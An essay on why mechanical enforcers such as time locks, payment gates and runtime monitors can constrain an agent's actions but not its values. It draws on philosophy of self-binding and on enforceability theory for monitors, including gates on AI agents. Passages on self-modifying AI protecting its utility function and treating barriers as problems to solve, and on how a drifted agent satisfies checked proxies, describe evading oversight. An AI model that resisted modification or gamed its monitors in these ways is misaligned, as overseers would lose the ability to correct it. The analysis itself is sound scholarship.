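# Why mechanical enforcers constrain actions but not the values behind them

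## Delegating the protection of one's values to a device

A mechanical enforcer is a device that permits, blocks or alters an agent's actions according to a fixed test and has no aims of its own. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a committee or a computer program. Examples of enforcers include time locks on bank safes, spending limits on payment cards, and cryptographic protocols that release funds only when a transaction is signed with the right keys. Usually one party uses such a device to control another, but an agent can also use one on itself. An agent's values are the things it cares about for their own sake and that guide its choices from one situation to the next. It may fear that these values will change and want its present ones to keep guiding its choices. An enforcer that an agent installs for that purpose is a value lock.

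Economists and philosophers have long studied people who restrict their own future choices to guard against temptation. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have asked whether a machine able to rewrite its own program would keep its goals. Both groups face the difficulty that a value lock can act only on what it can check, which is what the agent does, sends or stores. If an agent's values are something more than that, a lock may hold the agent's conduct in place while the values behind it change.

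### Why an agent would guard its values

An agent uses its current values to judge all its options, including those that would change its values. If it took one of those, its future self would pursue something else, and less of what it now wants would come about. It would therefore judge nearly every such change to be bad. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, concluded from this that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. (A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is to the agent.) In the transcript of the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of an agent that loves books but acquires the goal of burning them, through some mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion. The changed agent would work against its original goal, which is worse than neglecting it.

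The argument holds only under conditions, which Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out formally. In their model each action has two parts: something the agent does to the world, and a choice of the policy, or rule for picking actions, that it will follow from the next step on. An agent that they call realistic scores an action *a* after a history *h* roughly like this:

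Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ · V_now(h′, π_next) ]

Here h′ is the history one step later, E is the expected value given the agent's beliefs, γ is a discount between 0 and 1 on later utility, and V is the discounted utility the agent expects from then on. The agent forecasts the future using the policy it would actually have after the change (π_next), and evaluates that future using its current utility function (u_now). Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent which starts out optimal by this score moves only to policies that are equally good by its original utility function, at least in the situations it actually reaches. This is because adopting a policy that would act worse by the original utility function after some possible observation lowers the score, so the agent does not adopt it.

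The result requires both ingredients. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it reset its own utility function to a constant 1. A "hedonistic" agent, which judges each future by the utility function it will have then, exploits the bug because it will get a utility of 1 whether or not it wins. An "ignorant" agent, which predicts the future as if its policy could never change, has no reason to make or avoid such a modification, and may badly damage itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that the change would make its later self play worse chess, so it doesn't make it.

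Even agents of the right kind may sometimes have reason to change their goals. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with one example, in which an agent in a conflict may gain by adding a taste for retribution, even when harmful to itself, to its utility function and letting its opponent see the change, because the threat deters the opponent. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes another environment in which an agent would probably alter its own utility function. Goal preservation is therefore a strong tendency rather than a law, and the case for a value lock requires no more than that.

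A more serious problem is that an agent may want to keep its goals and fail to. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) concludes that when an agent optimises imperfectly, its alignment with its original goals can deteriorate exponentially through self-modification, whereas limited knowledge alone does not have this effect. Everitt and colleagues set aside the possibility that somebody else changes the agent's utility function. For people this is surely the ordinary case, since company, money and flattery do much to change what they value. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) treats a mechanical version of it in a toy universe. If a physical process would corrupt the agent's reward function unless the agent intervened, the agent has an incentive to intervene, and installing a lock is one way to do so early.

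### Ulysses at the mast

The standard model of self-binding comes from book 12 of the *Odyssey*. Ulysses knows that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song no sailor can resist. In the English text on Perseus, a digital library of classical literature, he orders his men to lash him to the mast and, if he begs for release, to bind him "more tightly still". He stops their ears with wax. When he hears the song, he longs to hear more and signals with a frown that they should free him, but two of them add stronger bonds. They untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

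The social theorist Jon Elster made this episode a standard example in the theory of rational choice. On his definition, as reported by Verbeek (2007) in *Rational Self-Commitment*, an agent binds itself when it acts now so that it will later have only some of the options it would otherwise have had, and when binding itself is easier and less demanding than making the right choice later, unaided. The rope influences Ulysses causally, by removing the option of leaving the ship rather than by giving him a reason to stay. He wants to reach the Sirens as much as he would without the rope, and *Ulysses' will* (2012) therefore classes external constraints as a proper form of self-control but not as a form of willpower.

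People don't need to guard against every change of preference they foresee. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, contrasts two travellers who both know that they will want to watch the late film. One makes sure that the hotel room has a television. The other asks for a room without one, and would even pay extra to have it disconnected. The first treats the later wish like any other, to be satisfied if the budget allows, while the second regards it as an intrusion. Verbeek describes an eleven-year-old called Mark who finds girls repellent but has noticed that slightly older boys come to like them. Mark foresees a change of values as clearly as Ulysses does, but he has no particular reason to distrust the judgement of his sixteen-year-old self, and it would be silly of him to take steps against the change. The changes worth guarding against are cases of value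 drift, meaning changes that an agent's earlier values would not have endorsed.

Ulysses is an easier case than drift in one respect, because his old values come back. The song affects him only briefly, and he is grateful once the crew untie him. *Binding the Self* (Franklin-Hall, 2023) argues that a person has authority to bind her later self only insofar as her earlier will expresses the values she still has later better than her later will does. A smoker who has given her cigarettes to a friend probably passes that test. An agent whose values have been replaced for good probably fails it, because none of the old values remain for the earlier will to express. Unlike Ulysses's ropes, a value lock for lasting drift would therefore have to hold for years against an agent that will never be glad of it.

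### Why a device makes an attractive guardian

Ulysses relied on a rope and a crew, and the crew was the riskier of the two. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the order or the one now cancelling it. Schelling raises the same problem about promises. If a friend promises to thwart someone's later wishes, and that person then releases the friend from the promise, may the friend still keep it? He thinks most everyday cases are easy. Nobody blames the sailors in the film of *Moby Dick* who hold Ahab down while the blacksmith cauterises his stump, though Ahab pleads with them lucidly until the iron touches him. Other cases, such as a daughter starving herself to be thin, are hard. Schelling also notes that helpers have their own stakes in how other people behave, so a human guardian's judgment partly reflects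 what suits the guardian.

Derek Parfit, a philosopher of personal identity, devised an example in which the guardian is supposed to be incorruptible. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes it in full. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise not to consent even if he asks her to. In middle age he does ask, and she refuses, saying that the man she promised no longer exists to release her.

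Beck objects that the wife has aged too. By Parfit's own account, psychological connections weaken a great deal over twenty years. If that is enough to make the husband a new self, it should be enough to make the wife one, and the new wife never promised anything but can still revoke the document. Even if one rejects Parfit's theory of persons, a guardian that has values can come to hold different ones. The wife's values may even drift in step with her husband's, since the couple share a household and an income.

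The document has no such weakness. Without the clause about the wife, it would have taken effect automatically. A device has no values that could drift, it does not tire, and nobody can persuade it, because it cannot weigh what a petitioner tells it. This is a large advantage for an agent that expects to become a skilled advocate for the wrong cause. But the device also cannot notice anything it cannot weigh, whereas the wife in Parfit's example could at least tell that her husband had changed.

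### The steward and the relief fund

For example, a steward, which could be a person, a committee or a program, runs a relief fund of 1,000,000 for the hungry of a town. It cares about feeding them but suspects that in a few years it may care about something else, so it places a separate program between itself and the bank. This program releases a payment only if the payee is on a list of charities that the steward signed at the outset, the amount is at most 10,000, and the payee has had no other payment that week.

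Each of these conditions is a predicate, a yes-or-no test that a machine can compute from the trace. The trace is the step-by-step record of what the agent does in one run, which here is a list of payees, amounts and dates. The steward cares about payees and amounts only as proxies, measurable things that the program checks in place of what the steward intends, on the reasonable assumption that modest sums given to known charities will mostly pay for meals.

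Now suppose the steward's values drift, and it comes to care about the prosperity of one charity on the list, which an ally runs and which no longer serves much food. Every Monday it sends this charity 10,000. After 52 weeks the ally has 520,000, more than half the fund. The program has correctly approved every payment, because the signature on the list is genuine and no payment broke a limit. The program still did some good, because emptying the fund into one charity at this rate takes 100 payments, or nearly two years, whereas the steward could otherwise have sent the whole million to anyone in an afternoon. But the steward installed the program so that concern for the hungry would keep governing the fund, and nothing the program checked could show whether it still did.

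An agent *holds* a value when it cares about the thing in question, and an action *serves* a value when it brings that thing about, whatever the motive. Concern for the hungry can fail to govern the fund because the steward doesn't hold that value or because the payments don't serve it. If the ally's charity had been the best kitchen in town, a steward who cared only about the ally would have fed many people without holding the value. A steward who cared about the hungry might send the same 52 payments to a kitchen that wastes them, and so hold the value without serving it. The program would receive identical traces in all these cases.

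The general argument behind the example has four premises:

1. An enforcer acts only on predicates that it can compute.
2. The inputs to those predicates are actions, outputs or stored states.
3. No such predicate coincides with "the agent holds these values" or with "these values are served".
4. An agent with other aims will find the cases where they differ.

A value lock therefore protects a proxy for the agent's values, and an agent whose values have drifted can satisfy the proxy while defeating the original values. The first three premises establish that the lock protects a proxy. The fourth makes this dangerous, because a difference between the proxy and the values may do no harm for decades if nobody looks for it.

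Premise 1 is the strongest because it nearly follows from the definition of an enforcer, although the theory of computation adds a good deal of detail about which predicates a machine can compute. Premise 2 is nearly as strong, mainly because "stored states" is broad enough to include an agent's memory or the numerical weights of a neural network. A device that reads these has far more information than one that reads only a list of payments.

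Premise 4 is a claim about ability and effort, so a clumsy or lazy agent could falsify it. The reasoning that motivates the lock gives the premise some support. Omohundro warned designers who hope to stop a capable system from modifying itself that it will treat any barriers as "problems to solve". A steward whose values have drifted is in the same position as that system, facing a barrier its earlier self put up. It also has as much reason to preserve its new values as the earlier steward had to preserve the old ones, since the argument for goal preservation applies whatever the goals are. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to fail once people aim at it, also supports the premise.

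Most of the dispute is over premise 3, that no computable test can determine whether someone holds a value or whether that value is served. Whether the premise is true depends on what values are, which philosophers disagree about. If holding a value is just having certain dispositions to act, or being in a certain internal state, then a device with enough access might in principle test for it, and the first half of the premise would be false. The second half would still hold, because whether the town's hungry ate depends on what the charity did after the money left the account.

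## What it means for values to lie behind actions

The steward may send 10,000 to a soup kitchen one Monday because it cares whether the town's hungry eat. It may instead do so because it wants to empty the account by spring, because it likes the kitchen's director, or because it has paid that kitchen every Monday for years. Of these motives, the lock was meant to protect only concern for the hungry.

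### Values, desires, goals and habits

The working definition of a value is something that an agent cares about for its own sake and that guides its choices. A condition about reflection makes this more precise. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) says a person's values are the principles and ends that he would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving himself, as defining a good and defensible life. The nearest equivalent for a program is that the value is part of the standard by which it ranks outcomes, rather than a quirk that interferes with the ranking.

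A person's desires can differ from his values in two ways. First, he may want something he doesn't value at all. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see no worth in doing so, not even a small worth that other considerations outweigh. Second, he may value what he wants, but want it more strongly than something he values more. Watson stresses that we can't separate a person's values from his other desires by listing what he wants, because the difference lies in why he wants it. Someone may want to eat because he is hungry, because he wants to be well nourished, or because he enjoys eating.

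A goal is a state of affairs that an agent is trying to reach and can complete, such as emptying an account by spring. One value can produce many goals. If a steward was paying the account's money to a kitchen for the hungry and the kitchen closed, a steward who cared about the hungry would look for another kitchen, while one who only wanted to empty the account would pay anyone. Habits also differ from values, because a habit can persist even when the agent doesn't think the action is worth doing. Watson gives the example of a man who was raised to avoid divorce in all cases and still recoils from it, although he sees no justification for continuing his own marriage. Such attitudes are easily mistaken for values because people express them in moral language and feel guilty when they go against them, so asking an agent what it values is not a reliable test.

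Harry Frankfurt proposed a different criterion in a 1971 essay, which appears in the anthology *Free Will* (Watson, 1982). He imagines two drug addicts who both give in to their cravings every time. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. This is a second-order volition, a desire about which of one's desires should lead to action. The other addict does not care which of his desires he acts on, and Frankfurt calls such an agent a wanton.

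Watson objects that a second-order volition is just another desire, and that a person might be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton is to his first-order ones. Frankfurt had answered that a decisive commitment ends the series of higher-order desires, which Watson finds arbitrary. In Frankfurt's later articles, as Scanlon describes them, having the will one wants depends on identifying wholeheartedly with some of one's higher-order attitudes. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* makes a similar complaint about Watson's own proposal, arguing that without reasons for holding his "rational" values, Watson has only moved the regress from desires to values.

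Both proposals share another weakness, which matters more for a value lock. An agent whose values somebody has replaced may endorse the new ones calmly and wholeheartedly. In his introduction to the anthology, Watson raises the possibility that the citizens of Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions to like their lives, have perfectly effective second-order volitions, and he admits that the problem applies to his own account. The steward that now favours its ally could likewise pass any test of sincerity. Examining the present agent can reveal at most its current values, but detecting drift also requires knowing what it valued before and which changes it would have endorsed under those earlier values.

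### Three accounts of what a value is

The steward's concern for the hungry could be a pattern in its choices, an internal state that causes those choices, or part of the best way to make sense of the steward as an agent. Whether a device could test for the concern depends on which of these is right.

The first account comes from the theory of revealed preference, in which economists infer an agent's preferences from what it chooses. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, separate two claims that go by this name. One is that economists should use only choices as evidence when they test their theories. The other is that preferences are nothing real beyond patterns of choice, which would make values patterns too. An economist can accept the claim about evidence without the claim about what exists, just as a physicist who sees only trails in a cloud chamber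 can believe in electrons.

In simple cases, an agent's choices reveal its values. If the steward's choices from every possible menu of charities satisfy the standard consistency conditions, exactly one preference ordering fits them, and that ordering contains no information beyond the choices. A device with a record of all those choices could determine the steward's values, so the first half of premise 3, that no computable test can determine whether an agent holds a value, would be false in principle. But the trace is incomplete, because choices reveal preferences only among available options and the lock has removed most of them. If a steward would send the money to its ally's private account but the lock prevents it, its trace looks like that of a donor who favours one charity.

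Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states that lead people to choose as they do. They argue that the best theories of decision posit such states. Scientists normally accept what their best theories posit unless they have independent reason to doubt the theories, and Dietrich and List think economists should do the same. They report that the philosopher Daniel Hausman reaches realism about beliefs and desires more directly, by counting them as part of commonsense reality, like tables and chairs, rather than as hidden entities like electrons.

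In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest who can choose a large, a medium or a small apple takes the medium one. When only the medium and the small are left, he takes the small. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. Politeness would explain them, but so would a wish for the host's approval. Dietrich and List hold that there can be a fact about which explanation is correct even if the choices fit both, and that the guest's own account, his behaviour elsewhere or physiological evidence may help to identify the correct one.

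If mentalism is true, the first half of premise 3 becomes an empirical claim about what a device can access. A device that reads only payments will miss the steward's motive, but one that reads the steward's memory or brain might find it. Dietrich and List warn against reducing mental states to the brain processes that underlie them. A device with all the physical readings would still need a correct account of which physical states amount to caring about the hungry, and nobody has such an account for people.

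The third account is interpretivism, whose best-known defenders are the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Roughly, an agent has whatever beliefs and values the best overall interpretation of it assigns. Davidson requires the interpreter to be charitable, which means interpreting the agent as largely rational and right about the world. Dennett puts more weight on prediction. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if one can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them.

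Suppose an interpreter sees 52 payments to one charity and takes them as a sign of loyalty to an excellent kitchen. She then learns that the kitchen has stopped serving meals, and that the steward knows this and dines with the director. Her verdict changes, and almost any further fact could change it again. This is a problem for an enforcer, which applies a test fixed in advance. A program that weighed all the evidence would be judging as the wife does in Parfit's example when she decides that her husband has changed. It would then also be open to pleas and lies, which the steward chose a device to avoid. Interpretivism also allows that two interpretations might fit equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. Formal results on inferring values from behaviour make this worry precise.

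### The behaviourist objection

A behaviourist would object that values are not hidden, since people find out what others value from what they do and say. Even Watson concedes that never being inclined to act on a supposed value would count against a person's having it. Block (1981) reports in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle took brittleness to be merely the fact of breaking easily, not a cause of breaking. Perhaps caring about the hungry is likewise just being disposed to feed them in whatever circumstances arise. If so, a device that fixed what the steward does in every possible situation would also fix its values, and there would be nothing behind the actions for drift to change.

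Mentalists can't easily defend their view by adopting functionalism, which holds that values are inner states but that a state counts as a value because of its role in turning experience into action. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues, against Dietrich and List, that functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, a mentalist who defines values wholly by their role can't claim, any more than a behaviourist can, that values include something beyond the link between inputs and outputs.

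Much of this seems right, but the objection works only if there is a lock on every action in every situation. Suppose each week's news about the town can take only 100 forms. A table giving the correct payments for every possible year of news would need 100^52, or 10^104, entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A short rule such as "pay the kitchen that serves the most meals" covers all those years, but a device can apply it only if it can find out how many meals each kitchen serves. The conditions that the program at the bank can check, such as payees and amounts, still allow many actions, including the ones a drifted steward would choose.

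The lock fixes only the combined dispositions of the steward and the program. Together they will never pay a private account, but the steward alone is still disposed to request such a payment, and would make it if the program failed. A behaviourist who identifies the steward's values with the steward's own dispositions should therefore conclude that those values have drifted despite the lock. To prevent that drift, a device would have to act on the steward itself, controlling what it tries to do and not just what it pays.

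The behaviourist also has to describe actions without mentioning motives. In another essay, Block points out that the same series of motions might be throwing or a dance to get ants off, depending on its mental cause. Similarly, a transfer of 10,000 might be a gift, a bribe or the repayment of a favour. If "every action" means every transfer, a disposition to make certain transfers is not enough for generosity. If it means every gift, the description already includes the motive that the behaviourist wanted to leave out.

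### A standby device and a lookup table

Two thought experiments from the philosophy of mind and action bear on these accounts. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argues against the principle that people are morally responsible only for acts they could have avoided. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will intervene only if Jones is going to decide on something else, using a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black, since Black's presence played no part in what he did. In a footnote, Frankfurt allows a programmed machine to take Black's place, so the example also applies to mechanical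 enforcers.

Such a machine could guarantee that a steward pays a good soup kitchen every Monday. One steward might pay because it cares about the hungry, and another because the kitchen buys its vegetables from the steward's ally. A third might be about to pay the ally directly when the machine forces it to pay the kitchen. The bank's record would be the same for all three. The machine's log of interventions would provide useful evidence by showing which steward it had to force, but it would not show that the first two stewards had different motives.

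Philosophers still argue about whether the story refutes the principle Frankfurt attacked. The machine has to detect some sign of Jones's coming decision, such as a twitch that always crosses his face before he chooses one of the two options. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out a common reply, that Jones could have avoided giving the sign and so had an alternative, if a slight one. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* goes further and maintains that anyone persuaded by such stories has fallen for a bad argument. These disputes are about responsibility and don't change the fact that stewards under the same guarantee can act alike for different reasons.

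The twitch also suggests that a device with a reliable sign to read could detect a decision before any action takes place, which a list of payments would not let it do. But if the twitch precedes every decision to pay the kitchen, whatever the motive, the device can't use it to tell one motive from another. When Black manipulates Jones's brain, he controls the decision itself, but he does so by producing a compulsion. By Watson's definition, this compulsion is not a value, because it would move Jones whatever he thought worth doing. A device that also rewrote Jones's judgement might give him a value, but it would be changing the agent rather than constraining his actions.

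Block's thought experiment tests the proposal that a system is intelligent if it is disposed to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say to it. He imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour. Their machine searches the list for a conversation that begins the way the present one has, and types the next line. It would respond sensibly to anything for the whole hour, yet Block thinks the only intelligence in its answers is the programmers'. Nobody could build this machine, for the same reason nobody could write out the steward's table. It still counts against the proposal, which was meant to define intelligence and so has to hold for any conceivable machine, including those that can't be built.

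Before describing his lookup-table machine, Block compares pain with intelligence, and this comparison matters more for values than the machine does. A person who is not in pain can behave exactly as if he were, if he wants badly enough to seem so. It is much harder to see how an unintelligent system could be clever enough to pretend to be intelligent. Values seem more like pain in this respect. A steward that is indifferent to the hungry could feed them faultlessly because it wants overwhelmingly to appear kind. This is a problem for behaviourism about values even without the lookup table, which adds a case where the system isn't pretending because it has no motives at all.

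The behaviourist's complete lock is in effect one of these tables. The early steward would write down the right payment for every possible history, and a mechanism would look it up. The payments would express what the early steward cared about, but the mechanism would care about nothing. Some interpretivists might reply that a system which responds this well to the needs of the hungry does care about them, whatever goes on inside it. Block partly agrees. He argues that if Martians traded and joked with people and wrote for human journals, it would be chauvinistic to deny that they were intelligent merely because their psychology worked differently. For the same reason, a device that searched agents for one familiar mechanism of caring might reject agents that care through a different one.

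### What others can compel

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant drew a related distinction between legality and morality. An action has legality if it conforms with the law, whatever the motive. It has morality only if duty is also the motive. In the best-known illustration, from his *Groundwork* (1785), a shopkeeper charges inexperienced customers the same price as everyone else because honest dealing is good for business. An auditor who checked his prices would find nothing wrong. The program at the bank, like the auditor, can at best establish the legality of the steward's payments.

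People who comply under threat of a penalty may still act for different reasons. Frankfurt describes three men. Each has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty for not doing it. The first is so stubborn that he ignores the threat. The second panics, forgets his decision and acts only from fear. The threat would have been enough to make the third comply, but he acts for his original reasons. All three do what the threat demands, so an enforcer that punished disobedience would record three successes.

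Kant also claimed that other people can force me to perform actions that are means to an end, but cannot force me to have the end. A court can make a miser hand over money for the hungry, but it cannot in the same way make feeding them his purpose, because to have a purpose he must adopt it himself. Kant's point is about what it is to have an end. As a claim about psychology it would be too strong, because people sometimes come to care about things they were first made to do. John Locke's argument that force cannot produce belief has met the same reply. Frankfurt makes a similar point about the will in his 1971 essay, where he says that a person who has lost his freedom of action without knowing it may form his desires as freely as before. Similarly, a lock that blocks the steward's payment to its ally does not make the steward any less free to want to make the payment.

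### Three ways to protect a value

An agent that wants to protect its values may want to keep holding them, to keep acting on them, or for their aims to keep being met, which for the steward means that the hungry eat. These usually happen together, but some can happen without the others in several ways, as the relief fund shows.

| What happens at the relief fund | The steward still cares about the hungry | Concern for the hungry guides the payments | The hungry eat |
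|---|---|---|---|
| The steward cares, and picks a good kitchen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The steward cares, but picks a kitchen that wastes the money | Yes | Yes | No |
| The steward cares, but pays its ally's wasteful charity under threat | Yes | No | No |
| The steward has drifted, but its old list names only good kitchens | No | Yes, through the old list | Yes |
| The steward has drifted, and its ally's charity serves little food | No | Only by excluding payees who are not on the list | No |

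The program does not directly provide the first kind of protection. It does better with the second, because the list still reflects the early steward's concern and rules out most of what the later one might do. But the list is also limited to what the early steward knew. If a kitchen on it stops doing good work, a steward who still cared about the hungry would remove it, but the program will keep approving payments to it.

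The third kind of protection doesn't require anybody to hold the value. As long as the kitchens on the list stay good, the fund can feed the town under a steward that cares only about its ally. For the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe, such an outcome may be all that matters, because keeping its goals is only a means to good outcomes unless its present utility function gives weight to its later goals. A person may also want to keep holding the value. The young Russian's document would get the land to the peasants, but it wouldn't stop him from becoming a man who would rather have kept it.

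## What a mechanical check can settle about behaviour

The document that gives away the young Russian's land and the program that approves the steward's payments both control what happens, whatever their owners later want. Computer scientists have worked out in some detail which rules about behaviour a machine can enforce, and the answer depends partly on when the machine checks. A monitor tracks a program as it runs and intervenes before a forbidden action, while a checker analyses the program's code beforehand and either allows it to run or blocks it.

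### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. These include firewalls and most of the parts of an operating system that control access to files. The program at the bank is close enough to count as well. It refuses a payment, whereas Schneider's monitors would shut the steward down, but he regards that kind of difference as immaterial.

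Schneider defines a policy as a predicate on sets of executions, where an execution is one possible run of the program. To find out whether a program satisfies a policy, we would collect every run the program could produce and apply the predicate to the whole set. A monitor never has the whole set. It receives one run, up to the present step, and no information about later steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. From this Schneider derives three conditions on any policy that a monitor can enforce:

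1. It judges each run alone. There is a test *p* for single runs, and a program satisfies the policy exactly when *p*(σ) is true for every run σ that the program can produce.
2. A failed run stays failed. If a finite run τ fails *p*, so does every run that begins with τ. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a breach through in the hope that later steps will make up for it.
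3. Failure shows in finite time. If a run σ fails *p*, some finite beginning of σ already fails it.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that something never happens. Any breach therefore shows in a finite part of the trace. Monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file, which might stop downloaded code from leaking what it finds. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it permits everything, and the first FileRead moves it to "file read". That state has a transition for every step except Send, so the monitor halts the program if it attempts a Send there. Given the sequence Send, FileRead, FileRead, Send, the monitor permits the first three steps and halts the program at the fourth.

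The relief fund's rules work in the same way, but they need a little more memory because the bank's program has to record when it last paid each charity. Several monitors can also run side by side and enforce all their rules at once, so the steward could have installed one for the list of payees, one for the amounts and one for the weekly limit.

### Access control, information flow and availability

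Schneider applies his conditions to three kinds of security policy. Access control restricts which operations a user may perform on which objects. It is a safety property because a run breaks the rule as soon as a user attempts an operation without the right to perform it, and nothing later can undo the violation.

An information-flow policy restricts what an observer can infer about a secret from a program's public output. Suppose the secret is a bit *x*, the public output is a bit *y*, and in one run both are 1. We can't tell from this run whether the program leaked anything. An observer who sees the 1 learns nothing about *x* if the program sets *y* by a coin toss, but learns *x* if the program always copies it into *y*. Both programs can produce this run, and they differ only in their other runs.

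No test on single runs captures the policy. Take the set of all possible runs, in which *x* and *y* vary independently, so that nothing leaks. Remove every run in which *x* and *y* differ. The remaining runs leak the secret completely, although each of them belonged to the original set, which leaked nothing. If the policy could be checked one run at a time, removing runs could never turn compliance into violation. In practice, monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property and guarantees secrecy. "No Send after FileRead" can serve as such a rule, but it also stops harmless messages.

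Availability, in the sense that nobody waits for ever for a resource, is unenforceable for another reason. However long someone has waited, they may get access at the next step, so no finite trace shows a violation. Setting a maximum waiting time turns the policy into a safety property. But Schneider points out that a monitor still can't enforce a deadline in seconds, because time keeps passing after it halts the program. If the deadline is a number of execution steps, halting the program prevents the violation because no more steps occur, but the user still doesn't get access.

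He gives a similar example from commerce. After a customer has paid, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it. The bank's program has the same weakness. It can stop the steward from paying an account that isn't on the list, but a steward who had lost interest in the hungry could leave the whole million in the bank without breaking any rule.

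### Monitors that edit, and events that nobody can stop

Many real monitors do more than halt a program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker model monitors called edit automata, which can also suppress a program's actions and insert new ones. They require such a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the rule. They prove that edit automata can enforce strictly more than safety properties, including some rules that require something to happen eventually.

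For example, a rule might require that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. A monitor that edits can hold each payment until its confirmation arrives, then release both. If no confirmation comes, no payment goes out, and the rule is still satisfied. At the relief fund, a monitor like this could withhold the steward's payment until the kitchen reported the meals it had served.

Edit automata don't help with information flow, however, because a monitor still receives only individual runs, as Ligatti and colleagues stress. They give an example of a policy that a monitor cannot enforce, which is that the cryptographic keys a program uses should be evenly distributed over all possible keys. Even distribution is a property of the whole set of runs, so it can't be checked from a single key.

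A monitor can observe some events, such as the tick of a clock, but not prevent them. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) rebuilds Schneider's theory around this distinction and illustrates it with two rules. The first forbids logging in for at least three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule because, although it can't prevent the failure or the ticks, it can count the ticks and block logins until three have passed. The second requires a delivery within three time units of each request. A monitor can't enforce this rule because, if no delivery has come before the fourth tick, it can't prevent the tick that breaks the rule.

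Both rules are safety properties in the ordinary sense, but a monitor can enforce a rule only if it can stop the event that completes the violation. Basin and colleagues show that whether a given rule is enforceable in this sense is decidable, though computationally hard, for rules that a finite-state machine can recognise, and undecidable for rules that a context-free grammar describes. The bank's program cannot stop a missed meal in the town, just as it cannot stop a tick of the clock. It might receive news of the missed meal, but only after it is too late to prevent the violation by refusing an action.

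The preprint *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to AI agents, meaning language models that send email, move money and call other software. It considers gates that receive each action an agent proposes and allow, block or replace it before it takes effect. These gates are strictly weaker than edit automata. A gate can't undo a payment that has gone through, and if it blocks a payment pending confirmation, it interferes with an agent that was about to confirm it.

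Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule without disturbing any compliant run if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise which partial runs are still good from the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about each action. The theorem assumes those answers are correct.

Three of Ray's rules for an email and payments assistant differ in what a gate needs to enforce them. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient needs only arithmetic and a trustworthy clock. A ban on sending anything after the user revokes access needs one bit of memory. But a ban on emailing personal information to strangers needs a judge of whether a text contains personal information, and the only judges available are fallible. For a judge with given information, there is a lowest possible rate of wrongly blocked actions for each rate of missed violations. Ray takes this result from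 classical statistics and notes that no combination of rules using the same information can do better. Nobody has an infallible judge of whether a payment helps the hungry either, though a gate that had one could enforce a great deal.

### Checking a program before it runs

A monitor is limited because it can examine only one run of a program. A checker that reads the code has, in a sense, access to every run, since the code determines what the program will do on every input. The checker is limited by what can be computed.

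The basic limit on mechanical checks is Alan Turing's halting problem. No program can decide correctly, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever end. Suppose a program *D* could. We could then write a program *G* that takes a number *n* and uses *D* to find out whether program number *n* halts on input *n*. *G* loops forever if *D* outputs "yes" and halts if *D* outputs "no". When we run *G* on its own number, *D* is wrong either way. We can confirm that a program halts by running it and waiting, but no procedure can confirm that a program runs forever in all the cases where it does.

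Rice's theorem (1953) generalises the result. It shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, which is one that some programs have and others don't. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) explains in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem covers only what a program computes, its outputs for given inputs. It doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which a checker can easily decide.

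Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that if a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human could run any program, strictly containing it would require simulations that are infeasible in theory as well as in practice. For any machine *M* and input *w*, one can write a program that simulates *M* on *w* in isolation and performs a forbidden action if the simulation halts. This program is safe exactly when *M* never halts on *w*. A checker that could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

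This result is about all programs taken together, and it doesn't rule out showing that a particular program is safe. If a program's code contains no instruction for the forbidden action and no way to acquire one, a checker can establish that by reading the code.

### What a certificate can establish

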